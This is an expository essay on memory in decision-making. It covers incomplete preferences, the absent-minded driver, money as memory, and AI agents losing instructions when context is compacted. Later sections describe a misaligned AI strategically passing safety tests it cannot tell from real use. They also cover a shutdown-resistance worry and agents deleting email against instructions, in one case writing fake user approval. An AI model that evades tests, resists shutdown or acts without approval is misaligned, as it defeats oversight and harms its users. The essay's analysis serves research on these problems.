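Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, avoids this by using the past only to break ties. The agent first drops any option worse than another still open to it, so Ines takes the undamaged piano. If several options remain, the agent avoids those that are worse than something it could have had earlier. The first step comes from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, whose rule also drops any option the agent considers equal to one already dropped.

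### How much Ines has to remember

Ines doesn't need to list everything she has refused. If she has turned down both A+ and A, she can forget A, because anything worse than A is also worse than A+. She can update her record after each refusal as follows:

- If the record already contains something at least as good as the option she has just refused, she leaves it unchanged.
- Otherwise she adds the new option and deletes everything that is worse than it.

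No option on the record is then better than another, so the record can never hold more options than the largest set in which she can't rank any two against each other.

Suppose the dealer sells pianos, canoes and bicycles, each in ten grades, and Ines can rank the grades of each kind but has no preference between kinds. Recording which of the 30 items she has refused would take 30 bits, but she only needs to remember the best grade she has refused of each kind. Refusing the lowest grade excludes nothing, so it counts the same as refusing none, which leaves ten possibilities per kind. That makes 1,000 memory states, which fit in ten bits.

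If she can see what she owns, she needs even less memory. The rule has kept her from settling for a worse piano than one she refused, so any piano she has is at least as good as any on her record, and it becomes the new entry if she gives it up. While she has one, she therefore has to remember only the other two kinds, which takes 100 states, or seven bits. In the original example, while she has the canoe, she needs one bit to record whether she has turned down A+.

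The record of refused options can be longer when preferences are more complex. Suppose two people each give every option a mark from 1 to 10, and together they prefer one option to another only if one of them marks it higher and neither marks it lower. There are 100 possible pairs of marks, and the record may need up to ten entries.

A more cautious agent needs no record. It keeps what it has unless someone offers it something it prefers. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) interprets incomplete preferences this way. Every swap is an improvement, so the agent never ends up with something worse than an option it refused. But it refuses many swaps that the rule permits. If Ines started with A, she would refuse the canoe even if she could then swap the canoe for A+.

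### What happens if she forgets

Suppose Ines forgets what she has refused and tosses a coin whenever she has no preference. She then has a one in four chance of losing the stool after the dealer's two offers. If the dealer keeps offering her a canoe for her piano and then a slightly worse piano for the canoe, she accepts about half the offers, and her piano gets about ten grades worse over 40 offers. The decline stops only when the piano on offer is so bad that she prefers the canoe.

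The dealer can't rely on this, as Gustafsson points out, because Ines may keep the canoe. Knowing the tree in advance also gives her some protection. Only one path leads to each point in a decision tree, so a map of the whole tree, marked with her current position, is an external record of everything she has refused. A map of only the choices still ahead doesn't show what she has refused.

She could also keep A+ because she foresees that, if she traded it for the canoe, she might later swap the canoe for A. This is another form of cautious compliance, since she avoids the loss by turning down the canoe.

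Gustafsson shows that foresight without memory can itself make her pay. Suppose Ines has the piano with its stool, and small sums of money don't affect her lack of preference between a piano and a canoe. The dealer will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

| Offer | What she has if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | the piano, less €10 |
| 2 | the piano, less €20 |
| 3 | the canoe |
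| 4 | the canoe, less €10 |

If she refuses all four, she keeps the piano and pays nothing. She knows all this in advance and works backwards:

- At offer 4, she has no preference between the piano and the canoe less €10, so she might take either.
- At offer 3, refusing might therefore leave her with the canoe less €10. That is worse than the free canoe, and refusing can't get her anything she prefers to the free canoe. She accepts.
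- At offer 2, the choice is therefore between the piano less €20 and a free canoe. She has no preference, so she might pay the €20.
- At offer 1, refusing might therefore cost her €20, and it can't get her anything she prefers to the piano less €10. She pays the €10.

If she remembers her refusals, she can safely refuse an offer. At offer 2, she has already refused to pay €10, so the rule stops her from paying €20. At offer 4, she has already refused a free canoe, so the rule stops her from paying €10 for one. She ends up with either the piano or the canoe and pays nothing.

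Forgetting can therefore leave an agent worse off even when it knows exactly which offers are coming. Petersen likewise shows that an agent working backwards with Bradley's rule can still suffer avoidable losses unless it also takes into account what it could have had earlier.

### Should refused options count?

Some philosophers object that even if Ines remembers A+, she has no reason to let it affect her choice. Peter Hammond argued in the 1980s that a choice should depend only on the consequences that are still possible. Gustafsson calls a version of this principle *decision-tree separability*. Under it, whether a choice is rational can't depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach, so the rationality of a choice is Markovian. When Ines chooses between the canoe and A, she can no longer have A+, so its loss is a *sunk cost*, like money already spent on a bad film.

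Edward McClennen defended the opposite view, which he called *resolute choice*. A resolute agent carries out the plan it adopted even if it would now choose differently without the plan. Gustafsson replies that acting against one's present preferences is irrational. Changing those preferences to fit the plan suggests that something was wrong with the original ones. And if adopting a plan makes it impossible to deviate, then adopting it is an extra option that the original decision tree didn't contain.

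Mark Machina argued in 1989 that risks an agent has already borne can still matter. His example is a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The coin favours Abigail. If the mother considered only the future, she would want to toss the coin again after every toss. Instead, she gives Abigail the treat because Benjamin has already had his chance.

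Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother chose her". Once the outcomes are described fully, the mother has no reason to toss again, even if she looks only ahead. But she still has to remember that she tossed the coin. Separability therefore limits which remembered facts can be reasons for a choice, without removing the need for memory.

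Ines could likewise say that she dislikes "having A after giving up A+" more than simply having A. Gustafsson rejects this because a lost opportunity, unlike a fair toss, is not worth caring about.

Wentworth gives another reason to take the past into account. Someone may prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences become consistent once "New York" is split into two states, one for each route, much as a flag for open requests makes the coffee robot's reward Markovian. Wentworth argues that such hidden states are common. In a financial market, for example, past trades determine how wealth is divided among the traders, which affects the market's next trades. These examples show that choices can depend on the past in an orderly way, but they don't give Ines a reason to make her own choices depend on it.

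In an online exchange with Thornley, Gustafsson said the objection was that Ines has no reason to exclude A when she chooses between it and the canoe, not that agents would have poor memories. Wanting to avoid money pumps isn't enough to justify the rule, because she could also avoid them by completing her preferences.

Thornley's best reply is that the rule never makes the agent act against a preference, and it protects her from every money pump that exploits gaps in her preferences. Thornley is also asking how advanced AI systems will behave, rather than what rationality requires of them. An AI system could follow the rule even if rationality did not require it.

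The two positions are closer than they seem. Gustafsson accepts that an agent can stick to a plan without violating separability whenever it doesn't prefer to deviate. The claim that deviating would be irrational does violate separability. Both sides can therefore agree that Ines may keep the canoe because she once refused A+.

They still disagree about whether she should have taken the canoe at all. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to give up A+ for B and then B for A. By separability, the mistake can't be the second swap, so it must be the first. Whether the first swap is rational also can't depend on what Ines actually does later. So she should never give up A+ for the canoe when she will later be offered A for it, even if she is certain she will keep the canoe. This is hard to accept, because she would be refusing a swap she is sure won't leave her worse off. Anyone who finds that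 implausible has a reason to doubt separability.

### Do the gaps last?

Wentworth later came to doubt that incomplete preferences would last. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. They score three of the toppings as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
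| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and are offered a swap to anchovy, then one from anchovy to pepperoni, John vetoes the first swap and they are left with mushroom. They can do better by signing a contract in advance, in which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. If one of these swaps would happen more often than the other, they can use a lottery to decide whether each veto is lifted, with the odds set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Overall, they then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer.

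Once they have signed, the pair act like a single agent with complete preferences. Such an agent doesn't need to record which options it has refused, since it can always choose the best one still available. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them.

They acknowledge a weakness in this argument. John and David consider the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. If they looked ahead while trading, they would see that anchovy leads to pepperoni and could accept both swaps without a contract. Petersen proves that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses by planning ahead and taking past options into account.

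However, remembering refusals can gradually have much the same effect as completing one's preferences. After Ines refuses A+, she will always choose the canoe over A, as if she preferred it. If she refuses the best piano, the best canoe and the best bicycle, the rule permanently excludes the other 27 items, though she can still choose freely among those three. Petersen proves that when options fall into separate kinds like these, the agent can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are kinds, however many unexpected offers arrive. If the surprises are only new routes to options the agent already knew about, it loses none of its original freedom.

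Wentworth objected to Petersen that an agent with this rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares such an agent to a mule that can't rank hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have chosen the water.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes using incomplete preferences to make AI systems accept being shut down. The systems would be trained to have preferences only between futures of the same length, so that they have no preference about being shut down sooner or later. Wentworth worried that such a system might pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop people from pressing it. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the system will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely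 each length of future is. It would then have no reason to give anything up just to delay being shut down.

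## The absent-minded driver: acting on a plan without memory

Ines wouldn't need a list of refused options if she had a map of the whole decision tree and knew her position on it. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who has the map but doesn't know his position. To get home from a bar at night, he has to pass one motorway exit and take the next. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1).

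### What one bit is worth

The driver can't plan to do different things at the two exits, because he can't tell them apart. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1. He can do better by tossing a coin at each exit, since he may then happen to pass the first and take the second. If he continues with probability p each time, his expected payoff is:

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

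This is highest when 4 − 6p = 0, so p = 2/3 and the payoff is 4/3.

| What the driver does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Always exits | 0 |
| Never exits | 1 |
| Continues with probability 1/2 | 1.25 |
| Continues with probability 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Remembers whether he has passed an exit | 4 |

Even with the best odds, he gets home on only two trips in nine. One bit of memory would get him home every time.

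### Perfect recall and Kuhn's theorem

A player has *perfect recall* if any two histories that the player can't tell apart contain the same sequence of the player's own observations and actions. *Conditional Recall* (2025) splits this into three requirements: players never forget what they did, never forget what they knew, and can always tell past, present and future apart.

The driver fails the last requirement because he can't distinguish two points on the same journey. Piccione and Rubinstein call this *absentmindedness*. A refund clerk with a calendar but no ledger has a milder problem, since the clerk knows that today is Tuesday but has forgotten whether Ana got her refund on Monday. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) points out that players who know how many actions have been played can't be absent-minded, though they may have forgotten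 what those actions were.

Perfect recall also affects whether it matters when an agent randomises. The agent can choose a complete plan at random before it starts, which game theorists call a *mixed strategy*, or randomise separately at each decision, which they call a *behavioural strategy*. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that with perfect recall the timing makes no difference, because either method can produce the same probabilities of every outcome.

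For the driver, it matters whether he tosses a coin at the bar or at the exits. At the bar he can only choose between "always exit" and "never exit", so a coin toss there earns him at most 1, while tossing at the exits can earn him 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein cite a 1957 result by John Isbell that an agent maximising its expected payoff can gain from tossing coins along the way only if it is absent-minded.

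With other kinds of forgetting, separate coin tosses can be worse than a single one. Suppose someone sets a random four-digit code on a safe in the morning and has to enter it in the evening. The safe opens if they remember the code, but if they forget it and draw another, the chance of a match is one in 10,000. A mixed strategy therefore assumes that the agent remembers which plan it drew.

### Why the driver may want to change his plan

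Suppose the driver has no coin and plans never to exit. When he reaches an exit, it is equally likely to be either one, so exiting seems worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is better than the 1 he expects from his plan. Yet he has learned nothing, since he knew at the bar that he would reach an exit. And if the same reasoning would have made him leave at the first exit, he can't have passed it, so he must be there now and should continue.

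Coins don't remove the puzzle. If he continues with probability 2/3, then over many trips three fifths of the exits he reaches are first exits and two fifths are second exits. Suppose he now picks a new probability p for this exit and any later one. His expected payoff appears to be:

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

The driver's expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3. But a driver who made this change at every exit would average only 1, the same as if he never exited. The calculation assumes that he followed the old plan at any exit he has already passed, although he would have had the same reason to change it there.

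On the road, the only plan he has no reason to change in this way is to continue with probability 4/9. That plan earns about 1.19, which is less than he would earn from the plan that looks best at the bar.

The driver's estimate of the trip's value also rises from 1.33 at the bar to 1.6 at an exit, although he was certain to reach an exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry note in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) that absentmindedness can change probabilities in this way without any new information.

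### Replies to the puzzle

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that there is no paradox. At an exit, the driver controls only what he does there. He should take his behaviour at the other exit as given, knowing that the same reasoning applies to it. If he expects to continue there with probability 2/3, his options are:

exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

continue now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

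They are worth the same, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best advance plan always passes this test.

A worse plan can also pass the test. Suppose the driver comes to two forks that look alike. He earns 2 for going right at both, 1 for going left at both and nothing otherwise. If he plans to go left at both, changing direction at just one fork would reduce his earnings from 1 to nothing, so the plan passes. Aumann and colleagues accept that a driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage.

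Itzhak Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997) proposes describing the problem so that no one faces the same situation twice on one journey. The driver becomes two agents, each equally likely to act first. Piccione and Rubinstein object in their answer to the replies, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), that this changes the problem. If one agent always exits and the other always continues, they average a payoff of 2, which the original driver can't achieve. If one exit had a red sign and the other a blue one, he could average 2 by exiting only at red, even without knowing which came first. To always get 4, he would also need to know the order.

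Piccione and Rubinstein also ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when he will face the same circumstances at the next exit. They agree that he should commit to the best advance plan, but they doubt that there is only one correct way for him to reason once he is on the road.

*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed on the online forum LessWrong in 2009, avoids the question of where the driver is. An updateless agent follows the policy with the best expected result as judged from the start, instead of revising its beliefs after each observation and then picking the best action. The driver's policy is a single probability p of driving on at an exit, and its expected payoff is 4p − 3p². This is highest at p = 2/3, so he chooses 2/3 at the bar and again at every exit.

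Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that the two decisions are linked only by the driver's poor memory. Many other problems in this literature involve an outsider who predicts what the agent will do.

This is an easy case for updateless choice, because the driver learns nothing unexpected when he reaches an exit. In harder cases, an updateless agent has to accept a loss that it could avoid. For example, it would pay €100 after losing a coin toss if being willing to pay would have earned it €10,000 had it won. Critics see no reason to pay once the coin has landed.

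*Evidential decision theory* also gives 2/3. Under this theory, the driver treats his choice now as evidence of what he does at every exit that looks the same, including one he may already have passed. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) combines this with beliefs about whole trips instead of single exits, which again gives the formula 4p − 3p². The paper shows that the best advance plan always passes this evidential test, and that any plan that passes it also passes the test of Aumann and colleagues. The evidential test is stricter, since it rejects the plan of going left at both forks.

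### Knowing the plan but not the position

These replies explain how the driver can keep to his plan or work it out again. An updateless driver could forget everything he decided at the bar and recalculate 2/3 at each exit. He would still earn only 4/3, because he cannot calculate whether he has already passed an exit. Likewise, a refund clerk may know the rule and still not know whether Ana has had her refund.

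Other people sometimes benefit when an agent can't tell which situation it is in. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety tests of AI systems depend on the system not knowing whether it is being tested. Volkswagen was able to cheat on emissions tests because its cars' software could detect when a test was under way.

Suppose a system with bad aims takes one test and is put to use only if it behaves well. It earns 0 for misbehaving in the test, 4 for misbehaving in use and 1 for behaving well throughout. This is the driver's problem, with behaving well in place of continuing. If the system can't tell the test from real use, its best strategy is to behave well with probability p = 2/3 each time. With n tests, its expected payoff is pⁿ(4 − 3p), and the best p rises to 8/9 for two tests and to 1 for three. A system that could count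 its tests would pass them all and then misbehave.

### Planning is harder without recall

With perfect recall, a computer can find a single agent's best plan in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that the task is NP-hard without perfect recall. This is true even if every decision looks the same to the agent and no path has more than three steps.

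Finding the best plan is hard because the payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities the agent chooses. The driver's payoff contains p² because he may use the same probability twice. More visits produce higher powers, and more kinds of situation add more variables. Any polynomial can arise in this way, and maximizing a polynomial is hard in general. The task is also NP-hard for agents that forget in other ways, so absentmindedness isn't the only cause.

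A computer could instead look for a plan that merely passes the test of Aumann and colleagues. This is no harder, but it is still at least as hard as CLS, a broad class of local search problems for which nobody has found a generally fast method.

The 2026 paper compares methods on 61 problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan finished only 28% of them. Methods that stop at a local optimum handled trees with millions of decision points, and they reached the best value in the reported cases where the solver had established it. But the paper constructs a problem in which these methods all end up arbitrarily far below the best plan.

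In a Nash equilibrium, the usual solution for a game with several players, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) notes that a game with imperfect recall may have no Nash equilibrium, and that deciding whether it has one is hard.

Forgetting is easier to handle when everything an agent forgets can be traced to forgetting its own actions, because computers can solve such problems quickly. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) extends this result to a larger class of problems, provided the players aren't absent-minded.

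### Ten tokens for a quota of ten

Piccione and Rubinstein don't allow their driver any external aid. Otherwise he could tie a ribbon to his mirror after passing an exit, and take the next exit if he saw a ribbon. The ribbon would hold the missing bit, and he would earn 4.

Tokens can do the same for a quota. An agent with no memory starts with a box of ten tokens and must surrender one each time it uses a resource, so it must stop when the box is empty. Unlike an agent that relies on coin flips, it can use its whole quota without ever exceeding it.

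The box has the same eleven states as a count kept by the agent, so the count still takes up memory. That memory is in the box, though, and the agent only has to see whether any tokens are left.

Other rules need other arrangements. For the farm's limit of three hours of pumping in any 24, someone could issue three tokens and return each one 24 hours after the start of the run that used it. The controller wouldn't need to remember the three waiting times, but whoever returned the tokens would. Maya, the consultant behind the Chinese Wall, could exchange one blank pass per industry for a badge for the company she chose.

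### Money as a record of past dealings

A coin works like a token that the seller keeps and can later spend. Suppose John has apples and wants bananas, but Paul, who wants the apples, has no bananas. Paul buys the apples with a coin, and John uses it to buy bananas from George. The goods end up where they would have if John had given Paul the apples and George had given John the bananas as gifts. The coin shows George that John has already given goods to someone else.

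Narayana Kocherlakota turned this idea into a theorem in *Money is Memory* (1996; journal version 1998), which covers economies where people can't bind themselves to keep promises. *Money* is an object in fixed supply that is neither useful nor enjoyable in itself. *Memory* means knowing the full history of everyone with whom one has had direct or indirect contact. Kocherlakota proved that, in a large class of such economies, memory lets people achieve any distribution of goods that money does.

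Dentler (2026), in lecture notes also called *Money Is Memory*, gives a version of the proof with three kinds of trader:

| Trader | Makes | Wants |
|---|---|---|
| French | wine | cigarettes |
| Swedish | paper | wine |
| Greek | cigarettes | paper |

Traders meet in pairs at random, and no pair can barter, because no two traders want each other's goods. Half of them start with a coin, and nobody can hold more than one. Labels can replace the coins if each trader is marked "coin" or "no coin". When a "coin" trader meets a "no coin" trader whose good they want, the "no coin" trader hands over the good and the two swap labels. Anyone with the full record can work out the current labels, so everyone has the same reasons to trade as they did with coins.

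The reverse doesn't always hold, because a full record can support agreements that coins can't. The traders could agree to supply anyone who wants their good, and to stop all trade if someone refuses. In Dentler's example, making a good lowers a trader's utility by 0.2 and consuming the one they want raises it by 1. The agreement holds if the discount factor is at least 0.43, while trade with coins requires at least 0.6.

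At a discount factor of 0.7 both systems work, but the agreement is worth 0.89 to each trader, compared with 0.41 for a trader with a coin and 0.03 for one without. Under the coin system, a French trader without a coin can't get cigarettes, and a Greek trader who already has a coin has no reason to supply them. Dentler notes that the one-coin limit, which causes part of the problem, is a simplification in the model, not a feature of money.

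A much shorter record can sometimes work as well as a full one. In *Money versus Memory II* (2009), Araujo and Camargo show that traders who are patient enough can achieve the best outcome by looking only at what each partner did in the partner's previous meeting. This takes one bit per trader, which records whether they refused to supply someone when they should have.

But that bit depends on whether the trader had a chance to supply anyone. If the record lists only what people gave, it doesn't distinguish someone who refused from someone nobody asked. Araujo and Camargo prove that traders can't achieve the best outcome with such a record, although in many settings they can with money. Likewise, a log of the coffee robot's deliveries that leaves out the requests doesn't show whether the robot has broken a promise.

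When people have private information, money can achieve something that even a complete record can't, because money reveals less about what people did in the past. Awaya and Fukai (2016) construct such a case in *A Note on "Money Is Memory"*, so Kocherlakota's theorem doesn't extend to every economy.

### What an external record must do

An external record can replace an agent's memory only if it lasts until the agent needs it, is hard to forge, belongs to the right party and is available when the agent acts.

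Suppose the driver's ribbon falls off before the second exit with probability f. If he continues whenever he sees no ribbon, his expected payoff is 4 − 3f, or 3.7 if the ribbon falls off 10% of the time. He should go back to tossing coins only if it falls off more than two thirds of the time.

A false record leads to a different mistake. If a prankster ties a ribbon to the mirror before 10% of trips, the driver takes the first exit on those trips and averages 3.6 overall. Tokens likewise limit an agent only if it can't make more of them. Apple's limit on data collection had this weakness because it relied on a balance that could be edited.

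A genuine record may also be about the wrong thing. The stamped receipt at the refund desk identifies a purchase, not a customer, so if Ana has two receipts, she can get two refunds even though the rule allows her one. If two fishers get ten tokens each and can trade them, the tokens limit their joint catch to 20 tonnes but don't stop one of them from catching 15. Coins are even less tied to a person, because a stolen coin looks the same as an earned one.

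Finally, the agent has to read an up-to-date record before it acts. If a shop's branches share their refund lists only at night, Ana can collect one refund at each branch in one afternoon. Kocherlakota and Wallace (1996), in *Optimal Allocations With Incomplete Record-Keeping and No Commitment*, study how a delay in updating a public record affects the best outcome people can achieve in an economy that also has money.

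Even a shared list that updates instantly can fail if two clerks both check it before either adds an entry. A token avoids this because handing it over proves that Ana is entitled to a refund and uses up that entitlement in a single step. The files and pinned text that AI agents use as records don't work this way, since an agent can act without reading them.

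## The deleted inbox: AI agents that lose instructions when their context is shortened

An AI agent built on a language model chooses each step by reading a text that contains the user's instructions, the agent's earlier steps and everything its tools have returned, such as emails or web pages. Working on a task doesn't change the model, so the agent remembers only what is in this text and in any files it keeps. When the text gets too long, the software shortens it, and an instruction can disappear.

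### Context windows and compaction

A model's *context window* is the most text it can read at once, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested models with windows of 400,000 to about a million tokens. A single long task can produce several hundred thousand tokens.

When the text nears the limit, the software that runs the agent usually has the model summarise its work so far, then deletes the old text and continues from the summary. This is called *context compaction*, and most programs start it when the context window is 90% to 95% full.

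Shen and Li (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*, study an agent whose only memory is a short written note. After every step, the agent rewrites the note using the goal, the old note, its last action and what it now observes. This is the refund clerk's update rule, m′ = U(m, a, o), with a language model as U. Shen and Li divide what the agent loses into two parts. *Budget loss* is what would be missing even from a note of the same length written in hindsight. *Write-time regret* is the further loss that occurs because the writer didn't know what the agent would need later. An instruction such as "don't delete anything yet" fits into almost any note, so lack of space is rarely why it disappears.

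### Summer Yue's inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how an AI agent had started deleting her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program running on her Mac mini. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and had told it "don't action until I tell you to".

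This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which she said made the agent lose her instruction. A screenshot shows her telling it three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it kept running commands. One command was meant to bin everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut the agent down there.

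Reports differ on how much the agent deleted. The Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

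The cause is also less certain than the headlines suggest. Yue had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central quotes her as saying she might have missed something. And the loss of her first instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages. Those messages were all longer than the single word "stop", which is OpenClaw's built-in stop command, according to readers cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

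The test inbox couldn't have revealed the problem, because an agent that never fills its window never has to rely on a summary.

### Repeating the experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the incident with 460 emails, an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b, and almost the same instruction. The text was compacted once it passed 100,000 tokens. They then told the agent to continue, with a message such as "Keep going", but didn't approve any deletions. They made 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, with a different message each time, for a total of 100 sessions.

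| Stage | Sessions | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 100 | 0 |
| After compaction, all sessions | 100 | 30 |
| After compaction, summary kept the instruction | 25 | 2 |
| After compaction, summary dropped the instruction | 75 | 28 |
| After compaction, user restated the instruction | 100 | 13 |

The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the instruction was missing and in 8% of those where the summary had kept it. The 8% figure is rough because only five of the 20 summaries kept the instruction.

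In the last row, the agent had the instruction in its context in every session, but it still deleted emails in 13 of them. In one, it wrote a sentence that looked like the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, then deleted eight emails. These agents had the information the rule requires but didn't act on it, like a coffee robot with a flag but no reward for delivering.

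The agent obeyed the original instruction in every session before compaction, but a restated instruction worked less well, which is harder to explain. This may be because a summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam, although the user had asked only for suggestions.

### Which instructions a summary keeps

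Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 standing instructions, such as "use metric, not imperial", into long records of chats, tool use and online research. On average, the compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the instructions. A method that kept only the five most recent exchanges lost nearly all of the instructions, because the user had given them at the start. The refund clerk with a fixed window of recent transactions had the same problem.

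The summaries were about 300 to 860 tokens long whether they covered 10,000 tokens or 100,000. In the tool-use records, the better methods kept around 90% of the instructions when summarizing 10,000 tokens, but far fewer when summarizing 100,000.

An instruction's position in the conversation also affected whether it survived. One method kept 36% of instructions from the user's first message, 57% of those from the middle and 80% of those from the last message before compaction. The instructions most at risk are therefore the ones people give at the start, when they set the terms for the whole job.

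Users can slightly improve the odds that an instruction is kept. Calling it important raised this method's retention rate from 24% to 38%. Repeating it also helped, but the gains levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

### Keeping the task and losing the rule

Compaction can do this much damage to rules without making an agent worse at its task. Salle and colleagues gave AI agents long jobs, such as replicating a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch, and varied how early compaction began. GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the earliest setting and two at the latest, but its scores barely changed, and neither did those of Claude Opus 4.6. The exception was GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, whose score for replicating papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when compaction began early.

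The agent had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating: it could not copy the original, it could not use the internet, and the new program had to be its own work. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, the tenth left out two, and the thirtieth left out nearly all of them. Each summary was based on the one before, so once a rule was left out, the model rarely had a way to recover it. The model had been explicitly asked to include in its summaries any constraints that should persist.

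Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 of the three rules, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Salle and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the information is stored. An agent that forgets what it has built can look at its files, which record its progress, but the rules were only in the conversation. Together, the summary and the files were a sufficient information state for the task but not for the rules.

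The same thing happens when people work with coding agents. In 44 real sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

This doesn't prove that forgetting the rules made the agents cheat. When agents cheated at rebuilding programs, they began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include that rule in a summary.

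### Local policies and built-in norms

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested more directly whether losing a rule leads an agent to break it, using seven models and nine tasks. In each task, the agent received a rule, did some unrelated work and then got a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked what the agent did.

No agent broke the rule while it was still in context. After compaction, agents broke it 30% of the time. Agents that never received the rule did what it forbids 47% of the time.

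Chen also checked whether 405 shortened contexts still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 contexts that kept it, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 that lost it. In a further test, an agent broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen removed it from a summary by hand and never when Chen put it back.

Whether an agent obeyed could depend more on who wrote the summary than on the agent itself. The table shows how often two of the models broke a rule with each other's summaries:

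| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% |

A safety test of the model alone would miss this, because the summary is part of the system that has to keep the rule.

Five of the nine rules were local policies, such as spending no more than $100 or writing emails only in English. Compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points. The other four were norms that the models often follow without being told, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, and their violations rose by only 6 points. Training had already made the models likely to refuse, so losing the written rule made little difference.

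Where the agent receives a rule also matters. Many programs begin with a *system message*, which the operator writes and compaction often leaves untouched. Violations did not increase when the local policies were in the system message, but they rose by 50 points when the same policies came from the user, 45 when they came from a memory entry and 33 when they came from a tool.

Chen found similar losses in software that developers use to build agents. DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of runs with a summariser from the LangMem library, and in every run with a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages.

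### Pinning and extracting instructions

The simplest remedy is to keep the rule out of compaction. Chen had the software copy each rule into a protected list and put it back after every summary. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models, and the method used about 47 tokens per rule. The agents still completed 99% of the requests that the rules permitted, so they weren't avoiding violations by refusing everything.

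This is a tiny amount of memory compared with a window of a million tokens, but much more than the single bit the refund clerk needed for Ana. The clerk already knew the rule and had to remember only what had happened. If OpenClaw's designers had built in a rule about waiting for approval, one bit could have recorded whether Yue had given it. But a user can give any instruction, so the agent also has to remember what the instruction was.

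Pinning also requires recognising a rule when it arrives. Wang and colleagues used a second, small model to read each message from the user and check whether it contained an instruction that would still apply if the user changed the subject several messages later. If so, the model adds the instruction to a list, which the software attaches to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions. On questions where one answer followed the instruction and the other broke it, the share of answers that followed it rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. When the summariser itself had to look for standing instructions, it kept under 40% of them in long chats.

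The extractor does worst with instructions about what the agent may do, the kind Yue gave, and misses about 12% of them. It reads only the user's messages, so it would also miss a policy in a company document.

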